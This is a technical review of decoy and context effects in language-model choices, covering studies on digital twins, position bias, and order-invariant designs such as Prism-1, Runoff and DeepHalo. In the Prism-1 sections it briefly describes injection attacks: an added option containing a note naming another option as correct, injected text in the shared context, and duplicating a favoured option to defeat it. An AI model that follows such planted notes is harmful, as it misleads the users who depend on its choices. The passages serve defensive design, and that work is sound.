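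He and Liu set the temperature to 0, so the shares count scenarios and are not the model's probabilities within a scenario. A changed share therefore means that the model's answer changed in some scenarios, which is more serious than a small shift in odds. If adding the decoy did not change how a model ranked the two original options, its answer would change only in scenarios where it picked the decoy. For GPT-4o mini, assuming both conditions used the same scenarios, the top choice must have switched from the target to the rival in at least 38.5% of them.

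Their decoys were often better than phone A in some way, though, so they weren't true decoys. Of the 24 combinations of price and battery life that the template allows, 15 make phone C better than A on at least one of the two. For example, C can cost $600 when A costs $800 or $900. A much cheaper phone with the same camera and memory could make A look overpriced, which might explain part of the reversal in GPT-4o mini.

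Telling the models to adopt a personality changed the results a great deal. In GPT-4o, the effect ranged from 3.6 points without a personality to 22.8 points with a conscientious one. The effect was reversed in GPT-4o mini under every personality, and in Llama 3 70B when it was told to be neurotic. When told to be agreeable, Llama 3 8B chose the decoy in 8.4% of scenarios and the target in 7.1%, even though nobody should want the decoy.

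*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) assumes human-like decoy effects. It simulates a shopping agent that chooses by softmax and adds a bonus to a product's score when a decoy targets it, which is a universal logit with the attraction effect built in. Affonso justifies the bonus by citing reports of decoy effects in language models similar to the 20–30% shifts found in people. Results from He and Liu suggest that neither the size nor the direction of the effect can be assumed. However, the simulation's main conclusion hardly depends on this assumption, since the decoy bonus alone changed consumer harm by less than 1%.

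### People and their digital twins

A *digital twin* in this research is a language model that answers as a particular person would. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, created each twin by putting one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions into the prompt. They gave 501 people and their twins the same three shopping choices: one between two products, one designed to produce the attraction effect, and one the compromise effect. The products were printers, televisions and phone plans, described by price and quality. The researchers wrote all the descriptions for the study, so the model couldn't have seen them in training.

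They fitted a statistical model of how often each group chose the target, coding the two-option question as −1 and the three-option question as +1. Going from two options to three therefore changes the log-odds of choosing the target by twice the coefficient.

| Effect | Group | Coefficient | p-value | Odds of choosing the target multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction | People | +0.18 | 0.01 | 1.43 |
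| Attraction | Twins | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Compromise | People | +0.06 | 0.38 | 1.13 |
| Compromise | Twins | −0.54 | <0.001 | 0.34 |

People showed the attraction effect and the twins did not. Sample size is a poor explanation for the twins' null result, because the standard error of 0.14 puts the top of their 95% confidence interval at about +0.03, well below the estimate for people.

A more serious worry is a ceiling effect, because the twins' odds of choosing the target were about 17 times those of people. If people chose it half the time, the twins would choose it about 94% of the time, and a decoy could hardly raise that. A fairer test would adjust the prices until the twins were close to indifferent between the two original products.

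The reversed compromise effect can be consistent with IIA, because the odds in the table compare the target with all other options, including the new one. Suppose a twin chooses the target from the pair 90% of the time, and the new option, once added, takes 16% of its choices. Under IIA the target keeps 90% of the remaining 84%, or about 76%. Its odds against everything else fall from 9 to 3.1, which multiplies them by 0.34, as in the table. Peng and colleagues' measure can reveal a violation of regularity when the target's share rises, as it did for people in the attraction test. To test IIA when the share falls, one has to leave out choices of the added option and compare the target only with its original rival.

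People didn't show a significant compromise effect overall either. Those who took longer to answer did, so inattention may have hidden the effect in the others. A language model that shows no compromise effect on a particular set of questions may therefore be behaving like the average person who answers them.

### Similar choices for different reasons

*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) reports a much larger comparison with newer models, but it contains no decoys. The 12 models include GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek v4 Pro. Each of about 140,000 questions offers a choice between a standard and a premium product, such as two jars of jam, and only the context changes. For example, a *hedonic* cue presents the purchase as a treat, while a *functional* cue presents it as a routine replacement. The study can't test IIA or regularity because the option set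 never grows, but it does show how much can be inferred from choices that look human.

Every model chose the premium product more often after hedonic cues, as people do, and its share of choices more than doubled on average. To see why, the researchers then varied the prices and descriptions shown to ten of the models. According to the theory they were testing, a hedonic cue makes people care less about price and more about quality. Only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes, and 12% showed the opposite of both. The rest matched the theory on only one attribute.

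Similarly, if decoys produced an attraction effect as large in a language model as in people, that wouldn't establish that the model weighs attributes as people do. Sun and colleagues took their predictions from theory and earlier experiments and didn't ask people the same questions, so their comparison with humans is less direct than Peng and colleagues'.

### Possible causes

When a decoy does shift a model's choices, at least five explanations are available.

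**Position bias** is the easiest to rule out. In He and Liu's phone scenarios, the decoy is added last, which moves the rival from last place to the middle. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) reports that models choosing between honest and deceptive answers favour whichever comes last. A model with that bias would choose the rival less often once the decoy was added, making the target seem more attractive. The bias can be large. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested shopping agents based on 17 models with pairs of products. Order, ratings, price and promotional messages shifted people's choices by 4 to 10 percentage points, and shifted the agents' choices by more than 90 points in some cases.

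An even better control than rotating the options is to compare two prompts with the decoy in the same position, where the decoy is worse than A in one prompt and worse than B in the other. Position and the presence of a third option should affect both prompts in the same way, whereas an attraction effect should favour A in the first and B in the second. He and Liu describe neither control. Peng and colleagues varied the order of the three questions but don't describe rotating the options within a question.

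**Recall of textbook examples** would produce an effect in famous experiments but not in unfamiliar ones, so a test for it should compare the original wording with new wording. Peng and colleagues made a similar comparison for another effect, the tendency to stay with a preselected option. In a well-known organ-donation question, copied word for word, people showed no significant effect (a coefficient of 0.09) and twins showed a strong one (0.92). In a question about green energy with altered company names, people showed a strong effect (0.50) and twins showed no significant one (0.14). The researchers suggest that organ donation is more common in the training data. Recall would produce this pattern, but two questions on different subjects can't establish that it did.

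It may also help explain why twins did better in earlier work. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which introduced the dataset, reports that the twins reproduced most of its classic experiments, with exceptions such as a reversed sunk-cost effect, though Peng and colleagues put the success rate at about half. The attraction test used only new descriptions, which rules out recall of the wording but not of the general idea. He and Liu's published template makes recall of the idea likely, because it labels the third phone "Phone C (Decoy)".

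Researchers suspected early on that **instruction tuning**, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, causes these effects. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) adapted the original attraction experiment from 1982 and argued that tuning introduces biases. The natural control is to test the same model before and after tuning. But even if a bias appears only afterwards, the untuned model might already have had it without being able to express it.

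*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) followed this up by separating the effects of pretraining, fine-tuning data and random variation between training runs. It scores each model on many biases and examines which models have similar sets of scores. If pretraining matters most, models with the same pretrained base should resemble one another even after tuning on different data. It concludes that pretraining is the main cause and that randomness adds a little variation. This weakens the earlier explanation as an account of cognitive biases in general, but it doesn't show that every bias has the same origin. A small average effect of tuning could hide a large effect on decoys.

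**Imitation of people** is broader than recall of the experiment, since a model could pick up the effect from millions of ordinary descriptions of shopping without knowing about the experiment. The ideal control would be a model trained on text with the effect removed, but nobody has an obvious way to produce such text. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, instead varied a description of human behaviour in the prompt and observed whether GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B followed it.

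In one experiment, the models read that people preferred 11 units of one invented currency to 12 of another, even though the currencies had equal value. The models then favoured the first currency, but less so when it cost them more. They showed the same kind of bias after reading that people preferred 12 units to 11, which is not evidence that people like either currency more. They also copied loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, from scientific papers that called it a bias.

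In a decoy version, one group of prompts would include the statement that most people switch to the target, and another would include the statement that most switch to the rival. Neither He and Liu nor Peng and colleagues ran this test. Even a clear result would only show whether models imitate text in the prompt, not whether training on similar text has the same effect.

**Inference from the option set** would make some effects reasonable. A shopper who sees a $220 printer rated 75 learns that $200 is a fairly good price for one rated 80. In the model of *Associative Networks in Decision Making*, a dominated option is evidence for the option that dominates it, even when the dominated option is out of stock. An experimenter could test for inference by listing typical prices and ratings in the prompts with and without the decoy, so that the decoy adds no new information. If the effect disappeared,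 inference would be the likely cause. Neither of the two decoy studies includes this control.

Language models use answer options as clues. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) removed the listed answers from questions about what characters in a story believe. Reasoning models did substantially better without the list, because when they could see it they tended to try to justify one of the answers instead of working through the story. Qwen3-8B without reasoning did worse when the list was removed, falling from 55.7% to 51.0%. Shopping questions often have no correct answer, so the list may matter even more there.

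### With and without written reasoning

The decoy results above come from models that were old by late 2026. A literature search in October 2026 found no test of attraction or compromise effects that compares a 2026 reasoning model's answers with and without written reasoning. The closest evidence is about other kinds of context.

Sun and colleagues asked four Qwen 3 models the same questions with and without reasoning. Reasoning didn't reduce the effect of hedonic and functional cues on choice in any of the models, and it significantly increased the effect in the 8B and 14B versions. With one type of cue, which was almost an explicit instruction about what to focus on, reasoning shifted all four models' weighting of price and quality in the same direction as people's. Results with the other cues were inconsistent. The temperature was 0 without reasoning and 0.6 with it, so the comparison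 doesn't completely isolate the effect of reasoning.

The evidence on how reasoning affects position bias is conflicting. More reasoning reduced the preference for the last option in *Think Before You Lie*, but reasoning made position bias worse in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio task. This may be because a moral dilemma gives a model something to argue about, whereas a model that has to justify a choice between two equally attractive portfolios may start with whichever it read first. If so, reasoning could strengthen decoy effects in close choices, where a plainly inferior option provides an easy argument for the option that beats it.

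## A decision model built so that the axiom must hold

A designer can rule out decoy effects in advance by making each option's score independent of the other options. In *Prism-1*, a preprint from October 2026, Teng, Huang and colleagues prove that any model that ignores the order of its options and satisfies the choice axiom must behave as if it scored them this way. They then turned two existing language models into System One models that score options this way. Over five sets of questions, the average accuracy of these models was within one point of that of the same language models trained to pick from a lettered list. It was about four points lower on the only set missing from the training data.

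### What the two conditions require together

A decision model receives a text $x$, a question $q$ and an option set $S$. The proposition applies to any model that gives every option a positive probability. Such a model satisfies order invariance and the choice axiom in every context if and only if its probabilities have the form

$$P(o\mid x,q,S)=\frac{e^{s(x,q,o)}}{\sum_{o'\in S}e^{s(x,q,o')}}$$

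where the score $s$ depends on the text, the question and one option, and on nothing else.

The proof applies Luce's theorem separately to each text and question. Order invariance means that the order of the options doesn't matter, so the theorem gives each option a fixed strength for that text and question, and the option's score is the logarithm of that strength. Conversely, the formula has Luce's form and doesn't depend on the order of the options, so both conditions hold. An option's score can still depend on the text, but not on the rival options.

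The proposition describes only a model's probabilities, so a network that reads all the options together could produce the same ones if it had learned to ignore the other options when scoring each one, or to let them shift every score equally. The axiom would then hold only for those particular weights, and testing it on some option sets would not show that it holds on others. A designer who wants a guarantee for any weights has to remove the connections between options.

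In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, these connections run through *attention*. Each layer updates a token's vector using a weighted average of other tokens' vectors, and a *mask* determines which tokens enter that average. Teng and colleagues therefore bar any token that contributes to one option's score from attending to another option. An option's position in the input also must not depend on its place in the list.

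### One block per option

Prism-1's input starts with a shared context, which contains the text, the question and a prompt to judge whether the option that follows is the correct answer. Each option then forms its own block. If the context takes up positions 0 to 99, every block starts at position 100, so the options have no order. The mask lets a block's tokens attend to the context and to earlier tokens in the same block. No text follows the blocks, so no token attends to two options.

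Each block therefore goes through exactly the computation that the language model would perform if the prompt contained only that option. The network handles all the blocks in one forward pass and processes the context only once. At the last token of each block, it computes the probabilities that the next token is "yes" or "no", and the score is

$$s(o)=\ln P(\text{yes})-\ln P(\text{no})$$

Suppose a customer writes that a new card hasn't come. If we count only the tokens "yes" and "no", the block for "card arrival" gives "yes" a probability of 80%, and the block for "card delivery estimate" gives it 50%. Their scores are ln 4 and 0, which softmax turns into probabilities of 80% and 20%. Adding a third option, "lost or stolen card", whose block gives "yes" 20%, changes the probabilities to 76%, 19% and 5%. The odds between the first two options are still 4 to 1.

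Softmax is also the right way to combine the yes/no answers if they are independent judgments and exactly one option is correct. With two options, the chance that only the first is correct is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the chance that only the second is correct is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Dividing each by their sum gives 80% and 20% again.

No block contains an instruction to answer at that point, so the method needs training. Without training, the two language models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B, got only about 30% of validation questions right. Teng and colleagues fine-tuned them on 9,100 questions to raise the probability of the correct option. Prism-1 takes little compute to run. For a banking message with 20 possible labels, it typically processes 221 tokens, compared with 282 for a prompt with a lettered list. A program that adds a label needs to process only the new block, because all the earlier scores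 remain valid.

### Order invariance is not enough

Many System One models fail even the first condition. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, gave 1,700 exam questions to two versions of Jev and twelve open imitations, with the answers in eight different orders. Jev's accuracy varied by less than two points between orders because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Of the 855 questions that Jev 1.13 got right in the original order, it got 231 wrong in at least one other order. When the order stayed the same, the imitations gave the same answer to all eight identical requests on 91.9 to 100% of questions, but reordering the answers made them miss 23 to 64% of the questions they had first got right.

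Two earlier methods remove the effect of order completely. McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (*Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, 2024) introduced Set-Based Prompting, which gives all options the same starting position and stops them from attending to one another, much as Prism-1 does. It works on existing models without training. Egressy and Stühmer (*Set-LLM*, 2025) use shared positions and a similar attention mask, but they also let prompt tokens attend to later tokens, and they train the model to work with these changes.

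The mask is necessary because shared positions alone would lose information. If the facts "Paris is great" and "London is awful" start at the same position, the model can't tell which adjective belongs to which city. The mask keeps each adjective with its own city by preventing the two facts from attending to each other.

Egressy and Stühmer fine-tuned the small model Gemma 2B on the ARC-Challenge benchmark, with and without Set-LLM. The ordinary version averaged 55.2% accuracy over all orders of the answers, but it got only 23.7% of the questions right in every order. The Set-LLM version got 57.8% right in every order.

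Neither method satisfies the choice axiom, because both read the answer from tokens that follow the options and attend to all of them. In Set-LLM, one option can also affect another through the question, because the question's tokens attend to every option and every option attends to the question.

A toy network shows how a model can ignore the order of options and still break the axiom. Option A has the number 1 and option B has the number 2. The network averages the numbers of all the listed options, which gives the same result in any order, and scores each option as its own number times that average. With only A and B, the average is 1.5 and the log-odds of B over A are 1.5 nats. Adding an option with the number −3 lowers the average to 0, so the log-odds also fall to 0.

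Fine-tuning can make such methods more accurate. In *Order Independence With Finetuning*, Brown and McIlroy (2025) trained models on prompts in the Set-Based Prompting format, which is unlike anything in the models' original training, and accuracy improved significantly. But the answer still comes from text that attends to every option, so nothing in the design keeps the odds fixed.

Sorting the options alphabetically has a similar weakness. Adding an option that comes early in the alphabet gives every later option a new letter and position. The convention is also arbitrary. When Teng and colleagues reversed the alphabetical order, trained models changed 7.2% and 8.5% of their answers.

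### Flips, drift, switches and steering

Teng and colleagues measured order dependence by shuffling the options, and violations of the choice axiom by adding an irrelevant option, usually one borrowed from another question. They report four measures:

- The *flip rate* is the share of answers that change after one shuffle.
- The *probability drift* is the amount of probability that moves among the original options when the irrelevant option joins them.
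- The *switch rate* is the share of answers that move from one original option to another after the addition.
- The *steering rate* is the share of questions on which at least one of ten irrelevant options causes such a switch.

Suppose a model gives A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Adding D changes the probabilities to 45%, 35%, 10% and 10%. Leaving out D and rescaling the rest to 100% gives 50%, 38.9% and 11.1%. A has lost 10 points to B and C, so the drift is 10 points. The answer is still A, so the question doesn't count towards the switch rate.

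Drift is zero only if all the odds between the original options stay the same, but it gives little weight to improbable options. If B falls from 2% to 1% and A gains the difference, the odds between them roughly double, yet the drift is only 1 point. The log-odds measure that Rajput and colleagues used on Jev would register this as a shift of about 0.5 nats, even though it adds 0.005 to both probabilities.

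### Accuracy and consistency

The five sets contain 2,521 test questions, each with 2 to 20 options. They cover banking messages, newsgroup posts and decisions such as choosing a tool or the next element to click on a web page. The main comparison is with *letter prompting*, in which the prompt lists the options as A, B, C and so on, and the model's answer is the most probable letter. The table gives averages over the five sets, with Gemma 4 12B first and Qwen3-8B second.

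| Method | Accuracy | Flip rate | Drift, in points | Steering rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter prompting, trained | 80.4%, 77.9% | 7.1%, 7.4% | 3.8, 4.0 | 11.7%, 11.6% |
| The same, averaged over rotations | 81.0%, 77.9% | 2.3%, 3.0% | 1.9, 1.7 | 4.0%, 4.8% |
| Letter prompting, sorted options | 81.1%, 78.7% | 0, 0 | 3.4, 3.5 | 7.6%, 6.2% |
| Set-Based Prompting, untrained | 48.1%, 50.9% | 0, 0 | 9.8, 9.2 | 34.1%, 28.6% |
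| Set-LLM, trained | 75.5%, 72.1% | 0, 0 | 3.4, 3.8 | 11.2%, 15.7% |
| Prism-1 | 79.5%, 78.0% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Prism-1's zeros follow from its design, so measuring them mainly checks that the code works as intended. Its accuracy, which the design does not determine, was 0.9 points below that of trained letter prompting on Gemma and 0.1 points above it on Qwen. Neither difference was statistically significant, though this doesn't rule out a small real loss of accuracy.

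Training on shuffled lists did not provide the same guarantee. After three passes through the training data, one shuffle still changed 5.6% and 6.0% of the answers from letter prompting. Averaging over rotations runs the model once for every rotation of the list, so each option appears in each position. But the rotations of ABC are ABC, BCA and CAB, while those of ACB are the other three orders. Two users who list the same options in different orders can therefore get different averages.

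Teng and colleagues also count how many questions each method answers correctly in both the original and a shuffled order. By this measure, letter prompting falls to 77.8% and 74.3%, while Prism-1 stays at 79.5% and 78.0%. The measure favours an order-invariant method by construction, because shuffling can't lower its score. That seems fair for a user who needs the same answer every time, but ordinary accuracy is the better guide for someone who asks each question once.

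The steering rates are harder to compare than the table suggests. For letter prompting, the researchers tried each irrelevant option at the start, middle and end of the list. An option at the start also moves all the others down a place and changes their letters. When the added option came last, it steered letter prompting only 2–3% of the time, so most of the 12% reflects order dependence. In Set-LLM, an added option can't act through position, and it still steered 11.2% and 15.7% of questions. Set-LLM may therefore respond more to the content of irrelevant options than letter prompting does. (Its code isn't public, so Teng and colleagues tested their own version.)

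An added option can also contain an instruction, such as a note that another option is the correct answer. In the worst case for each method, such a note switched 55% and 31% of Set-Based Prompting's answers to the named option, and 23% and 10% of letter prompting's. It never switched Prism-1's answers, because the note can affect only the score of the option that contains it.

### Separating steering from noise in Jev

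Jev's probabilities vary between identical requests, so Teng and colleagues estimated the noise by sending 31 identical copies of each question and scoring them the same way as real changes.

| Measure | Shuffled or added options | Identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| Drift, in points | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Switch rate | 3.4% | 1.3% |
| Steering rate | 10.9% | 5.1% |

Noise inflates the steering rate most in absolute terms because a question counts if any of 30 attempts changes its answer. If every question had the same 1.3% chance of a random change on each attempt, about a third would have changed at least once. Only 5.1% did, which suggests that the noise affects a small group of questions where two answers are nearly tied.

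Subtracting the noise leaves about 6 points of steering, so reporting 10.9% alone would have nearly doubled the apparent effect. The subtraction is rough, since an added option could also make Jev's answers more or less variable. Noise matters much less for Mercury Decide, another commercial System One model, because added options steered 16.0% of its answers and identical copies changed only 1.5%.

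### Letting the options interact again

If comparing options helps a model choose, Prism-1 should improve when its blocks can exchange information. The first attempt allowed attention between options in both directions, and accuracy fell by 5.2 points on Gemma and 2.9 on Qwen. This is weak evidence against comparison, because the pretrained models had learned to read text from left to right and the change disrupted every layer.

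Teng and colleagues then tried two gentler changes. One was a *gated channel*, which lets each block attend to the last token of every other block. Adjustable gates in each layer scale the information that comes through. The gates start at zero, so the model begins as an exact copy of Prism-1, and training can open them if that helps. After training, they averaged only 4% of full strength, yet adding an irrelevant option now switched 0.7% of Gemma's answers and 1.0% of Qwen's. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points on both models.

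The other was a *comparison head*, a small attention layer at the end of the network. It takes the final vectors of all the options together as input and adds a correction to each score. Accuracy rose by 0.9 and 0.7 points, but adding an irrelevant option did not switch any of the answers.

The head could have broken the axiom, and the training objective rewarded only correct answers, with no penalty for violations. Training can therefore make a network appear to follow the axiom even when its architecture doesn't require it. The channel shows that a connection can cause violations even when it seems too weak to worry about. The strength of a connection is a poor guide to how often it changes an answer, because a tiny shift is enough when two options are nearly tied.

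The head is wired similarly to the open model Laya, which clearly violated the axiom on longer lists. But Laya's test measured log-odds, while the published result for the head is a switch rate, which stays at zero if the odds change without altering the answer. The head was also tested only with irrelevant options. It might have learned to compare close competitors and ignore everything else, in which case a clone or a near miss could still shift its odds.

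Teng and colleagues attribute the head's higher accuracy to extra capacity for scoring each option rather than to comparing the options. Other changes that keep the scores independent partly support this. For example, adding eight meaningless tokens to each block raised Gemma's accuracy by 0.8 points but lowered Qwen's by 0.7. A more direct test would use a head with the same number of parameters that receives only one option at a time.

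### What independent scores give up

The clearest sign of lower accuracy is on JevBench, the set without training data, where Prism-1 trailed trained letter prompting by 3.6 and 4.1 points. JevBench has only 139 questions, so the gap is five or six answers, and it was significant in just one of six comparisons. But it appeared in both language models and has a plausible explanation. Language models have already seen many lettered lists in earlier training, while Prism-1's way of answering comes entirely from fine-tuning and may transfer less well to new tasks.

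A model that scores each option independently can't answer some questions correctly, because the correct answer depends on the other options. For example, the odd one out among apple, pear and carrot is carrot, but among apple, carrot and potato it is apple. The first question requires a higher score for carrot than for apple and the second requires the reverse, so no fixed set of scores gives both correct answers.

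Teng and colleagues put "none of the above" in the same category, but it is a less severe problem because its fixed score can serve as a threshold. If correct options score above it and incorrect ones below, the model picks the right answer whether or not the list contains a correct option. The probabilities are less useful. With 19 wrong options that each score one nat below the threshold, "none of the above" ranks first but gets a probability of only 12.5%, even though it is certainly correct.

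A clone also distorts the probabilities without changing the ranking. Suppose B has 60% and A 40%, and someone adds an exact copy of B. Prism-1 gives B and its copy 37.5% each and A 25%, so a program that acts only above 50% would stop acting. Splitting B's share between the two copies, as in the red-bus example, would give them 30% each, and A would win with 40%. An attacker could then defeat any favourite by duplicating it. Merging duplicates before the list reaches the model avoids both problems, if someone can recognise them.

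The guarantee doesn't cover text in the shared context. If a customer's message or a web page contains "the correct answer is B", every block can attend to it, and B's score may rise. The odds between any two options would still be the same in every option set, so a model can satisfy the axiom while following a malicious instruction.

### Comparing only a shortlist

Many users can't retrain the model they depend on. For them, *Consider, Then Choose* (Huang, Teng and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same team, describes Runoff, a two-step procedure that leaves the model unchanged. As in Prism-1, the model first answers a separate yes/no question about each option, and Runoff converts the answers into probabilities. It shortlists the most probable options, taking as many as needed to reach at least 99% of the total probability, with a minimum of three. It then shows the model only this shortlist,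 in every rotation of the ranking from the first step, and averages the results.

The procedure never uses the order of the original list, so the final answer can't depend on it as long as the model always answers identical requests identically and no two options tie in the first step. The table gives average accuracy and flip rates over five sets of questions, this time without fine-tuning the two open models.

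| Method | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 4 12B | Jev 1.13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list | 63.5%, flips 22.8% | 73.0%, flips 14.4% | 80.6%, flips 5.3% |
| All rotations of the full list | 66.8%, flips 11.6% | 73.8%, flips 7.1% | 81.5%, flips 2.2% |
| Runoff | 65.8%, flips 0 | 72.2%, flips 0 | 81.5%, flips 0.9% |

Jev's remaining flips come from its noise, which can change the yes/no answers and therefore the shortlist. Runoff also takes less computation on long lists. With 20 options and a shortlist of four, the model reads 20 options in the first step and 16 in the second, compared with 400 for all rotations of the full list. Runoff does worse on MMLU-Pro, a set of harder questions that require reasoning, because the shortlist more often omits the correct answer. It trailed full rotation there by 1.5 points on Qwen and 3.1 on Gemma.

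Leaving the improbable options out of the second step matters because Qwen, like Jev, responded to options that it would almost never choose. In another experiment with lists of 20, Huang and colleagues kept the three strongest candidates in place and shuffled only the other 17. This changed 15.3% of Qwen's answers, slightly more than the 14.0% that changed when the three candidates were shuffled among themselves.

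The first step alone is order-invariant and satisfies the choice axiom, but its accuracy averaged 63.3% over the two open models, compared with 69.0% for the full procedure. Jev similarly lost accuracy when Rajput and colleagues asked it about each option separately. After fine-tuning, Prism-1 had almost no such loss on average. Much of the loss in accuracy therefore seems to come from using models that weren't trained to score options separately, rather than from the axiom itself, at least for tasks that resemble the training data.

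Runoff satisfies the choice axiom only in part. If the first step rules out an added option and the shortlist stays the same, the second step runs as before and the odds between the original options don't change. If the added option makes the shortlist, the model processes it together with the other candidates, and the odds between them can shift. Adding a sports label to a banking question would therefore have no effect, but adding a paraphrase of the leading answer might. Huang and colleagues measured flips and accuracy but not drift or switches, so the size of the shift when an added option makes the shortlist is unknown.

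## Networks trained to predict human choices

Prism-1's designers wanted the odds between two options to stay fixed whatever else is on offer, but a network that predicts human choices needs those odds to change when people's do. If a new train line changes how commuters split between car and bus, the predicted split should change too. The networks in this section all end in softmax, and they differ in whether the other available options can affect an option's score. Networks that allow this usually predict better, but that is weak evidence that the available options change anyone's preferences, because pooling people with different tastes can produce the same pattern.

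### Three designs

The simplest design uses a neural network to score each option separately. The network takes an option's features, such as the fare and travel time of a bus, perhaps with some facts about the traveller, and returns one number. For any one traveller, the odds of choosing the car over the bus are then the same whatever other options are available, so the network cannot learn a decoy effect from any training data.

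At the other extreme, every score can depend on the whole set of options. *Predicting Choice with Set-Dependent Aggregation* (2019) describes networks that give each option several scores and combine them with weights that depend on which options are present. Suppose each way of travelling has one score for speed and one for comfort. With constant weights, each option's weighted sum is fixed and IIA holds. But if adding a train to the set makes speed count for more, the odds of choosing the car over the bus can change.

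A compromise is to limit how many other options can jointly affect an option's score. The model in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (2019) adds up the individual effects of the other options and ignores joint effects. With ten options it has 90 parameters, compared with nine for Luce's model and 4,097 for universal logit.

Softmax is easy to add to all of these designs, but guaranteeing independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) sometimes takes more work. *Designing Graph Convolutional Neural Networks for Discrete Choice with Network Effects* (2025) extends a two-option model to several options. Replacing the last step with softmax is enough if the model doesn't have to satisfy IIA, but guaranteeing IIA takes an extra network that prepares a separate version of the traveller's characteristics for each option.

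### How DeepHalo builds a score

DeepHalo, which Zhang and colleagues presented in January 2026, lets the designer set the limit. It starts from a way of splitting any score that depends on the option set:

$$u_j(S)=v_j(\varnothing)+\sum_{k}v_j(\{k\})+\sum_{k,l}v_j(\{k,l\})+\dots$$

The term $v_j(\varnothing)$ is option $j$'s own value, and $v_j(\{k\})$ is the amount that rival $k$ adds to it. The term $v_j(\{k,l\})$ is the amount that $k$ and $l$ together add beyond the sum of their separate effects. The number of rivals in a term is its *order*. With every order included, the formula is the universal logit, so it is more restrictive only when higher-order terms are left out.

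The network doesn't compute these terms one at a time. It works as follows:

1. A small network turns each option's features into a vector $z_j^0$, using the same weights for every option.
2. A layer converts each vector into $H$ numbers and averages them over all the options, which gives a summary of the set.
3. The layer multiplies this summary by transformed versions of option $j$'s original vector and adds the result to $j$'s current vector.
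4. Later layers repeat steps 2 and 3 with the updated vectors.
5. A weighted sum of the final vector's entries is the option's score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

If $z_j$ is option $j$'s current vector and $n$ is the number of options, steps 2 and 3 are

$$c_h=\frac{w_h\cdot(z_1+\dots+z_n)}{n},\qquad z_j^{\text{new}}=z_j+\frac{c_1\,\phi_1(z_j^0)+\dots+c_H\,\phi_H(z_j^0)}{H}$$

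The numbers $c_1$ to $c_H$ are the summary of the set, and each layer learns its own weights $w_h$ and transformations $\phi_h$.

With no layers, the network scores each option separately, so IIA must hold. One layer multiplies a quantity computed from $j$ by one computed from another option, which gives single-rival effects. The second layer averages vectors that each already contain information about one rival, so it adds the effects of pairs. Each layer raises the order of these effects by only one because step 3 always uses the original vector $z_j^0$. In a variant that squares the vectors before averaging, $L$ layers reach order $2^{L-1}$.

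The limit isn't quite exact when option sets differ in size, because the formula divides by the number of options. If each rival contributes 6 and the option itself contributes nothing, one rival adds 6/2 = 3 to the score, but two rivals add 12/3 = 4 rather than 6. By the definition above, a single layer has then produced a pair effect of −2. Dividing by a constant instead would remove this effect.

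### A rival that changes one score

Suppose that car, bus and train each have a value of 0 before any interactions, and that the only interaction is that the train lowers the bus's score by ln 2, or about 0.69.

| Option set | Scores | Probabilities | Odds, car to bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, bus | 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 1 |
| Train added, no interaction | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 |
| Train added, bus's score lowered | 0, −0.69, 0 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.40 | 2 |

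Now a tram opens that is almost the same as the train and would also lower the bus's score by 0.69 on its own. A network that represents only the separate effect of each rival has to add the two effects, which makes the odds 4 to 1 when both run. If the tram makes no further difference once there is a train, the network needs a pair effect of +0.69 to cancel one of the two reductions.

Choice probabilities don't determine which score the train changed. Suppose instead that the train's own value is 0.69 and that it raises the car's score by 0.69 without changing the bus's score. Every score is then 0.69 higher than before in any set that contains the train, so no probability changes. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate only relative effects, meaning how much other options change the difference between two scores. The train shifts the log-odds of car to bus by 0.69 nats in both descriptions.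 IIA holds exactly when all such shifts are zero.

### Predictive results

Zhang and colleagues first compared models on three datasets without features, so the models' only input was the set of available options. One contains hotel bookings, and the other two contain San Francisco residents' choices of transport for shopping and for work. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood on test data, where lower is better. A drop of 0.1 means the model gave the option people chose about 10% more probability, on geometric average.

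| Dataset | Choices | Logit | Single-rival effects | Ordinary network | DeepHalo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | 2,310 | 0.774 | 0.756 | 0.752 | 0.748 |
| SFOshop | 3,157 | 1.726 | 1.569 | 1.552 | 1.526 |
| SFOwork | 5,029 | 0.948 | 0.816 | 0.812 | 0.807 |

DeepHalo came first on all three datasets, but single-rival effects account for 70 to 93% of its gain over logit. The test sets contain only about 300 to 500 choices each and the results have no confidence intervals, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. On SFOshop, a version of DeepHalo limited to pairwise effects fitted the training data almost as well as the full one (1.534 against 1.533).

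Removing a network's higher-order effects after training doesn't work. In simulated data with no effects beyond pairs, DeepHalo with a limit of two had an error of 0.09. An ordinary network of the same size had an error of 0.76 with only its effects up to pairs kept, and it needed effects of up to nine rivals to match DeepHalo. Its low-order and high-order terms had evidently adjusted to each other during training.

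Another simulation fitted DeepHalo to choices from all 15,504 possible sets of 15 options out of 20. Each set had its own random choice probabilities and 80 simulated choices. With about 500,000 parameters, the error fell from 0.042 at three layers to 0.013 at seven. This error is the distance from the observed choice frequencies. Even the true probabilities would have an error of about 0.027, so the deeper networks were partly fitting sampling noise. The simulation is therefore good evidence that DeepHalo can represent almost any pattern of choices, but it doesn't provide evidence that DeepHalo would learn the true probabilities.

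Two larger datasets include features such as price and travel time. They are 81,086 trips in London and 275,609 hotel bookings on Expedia.

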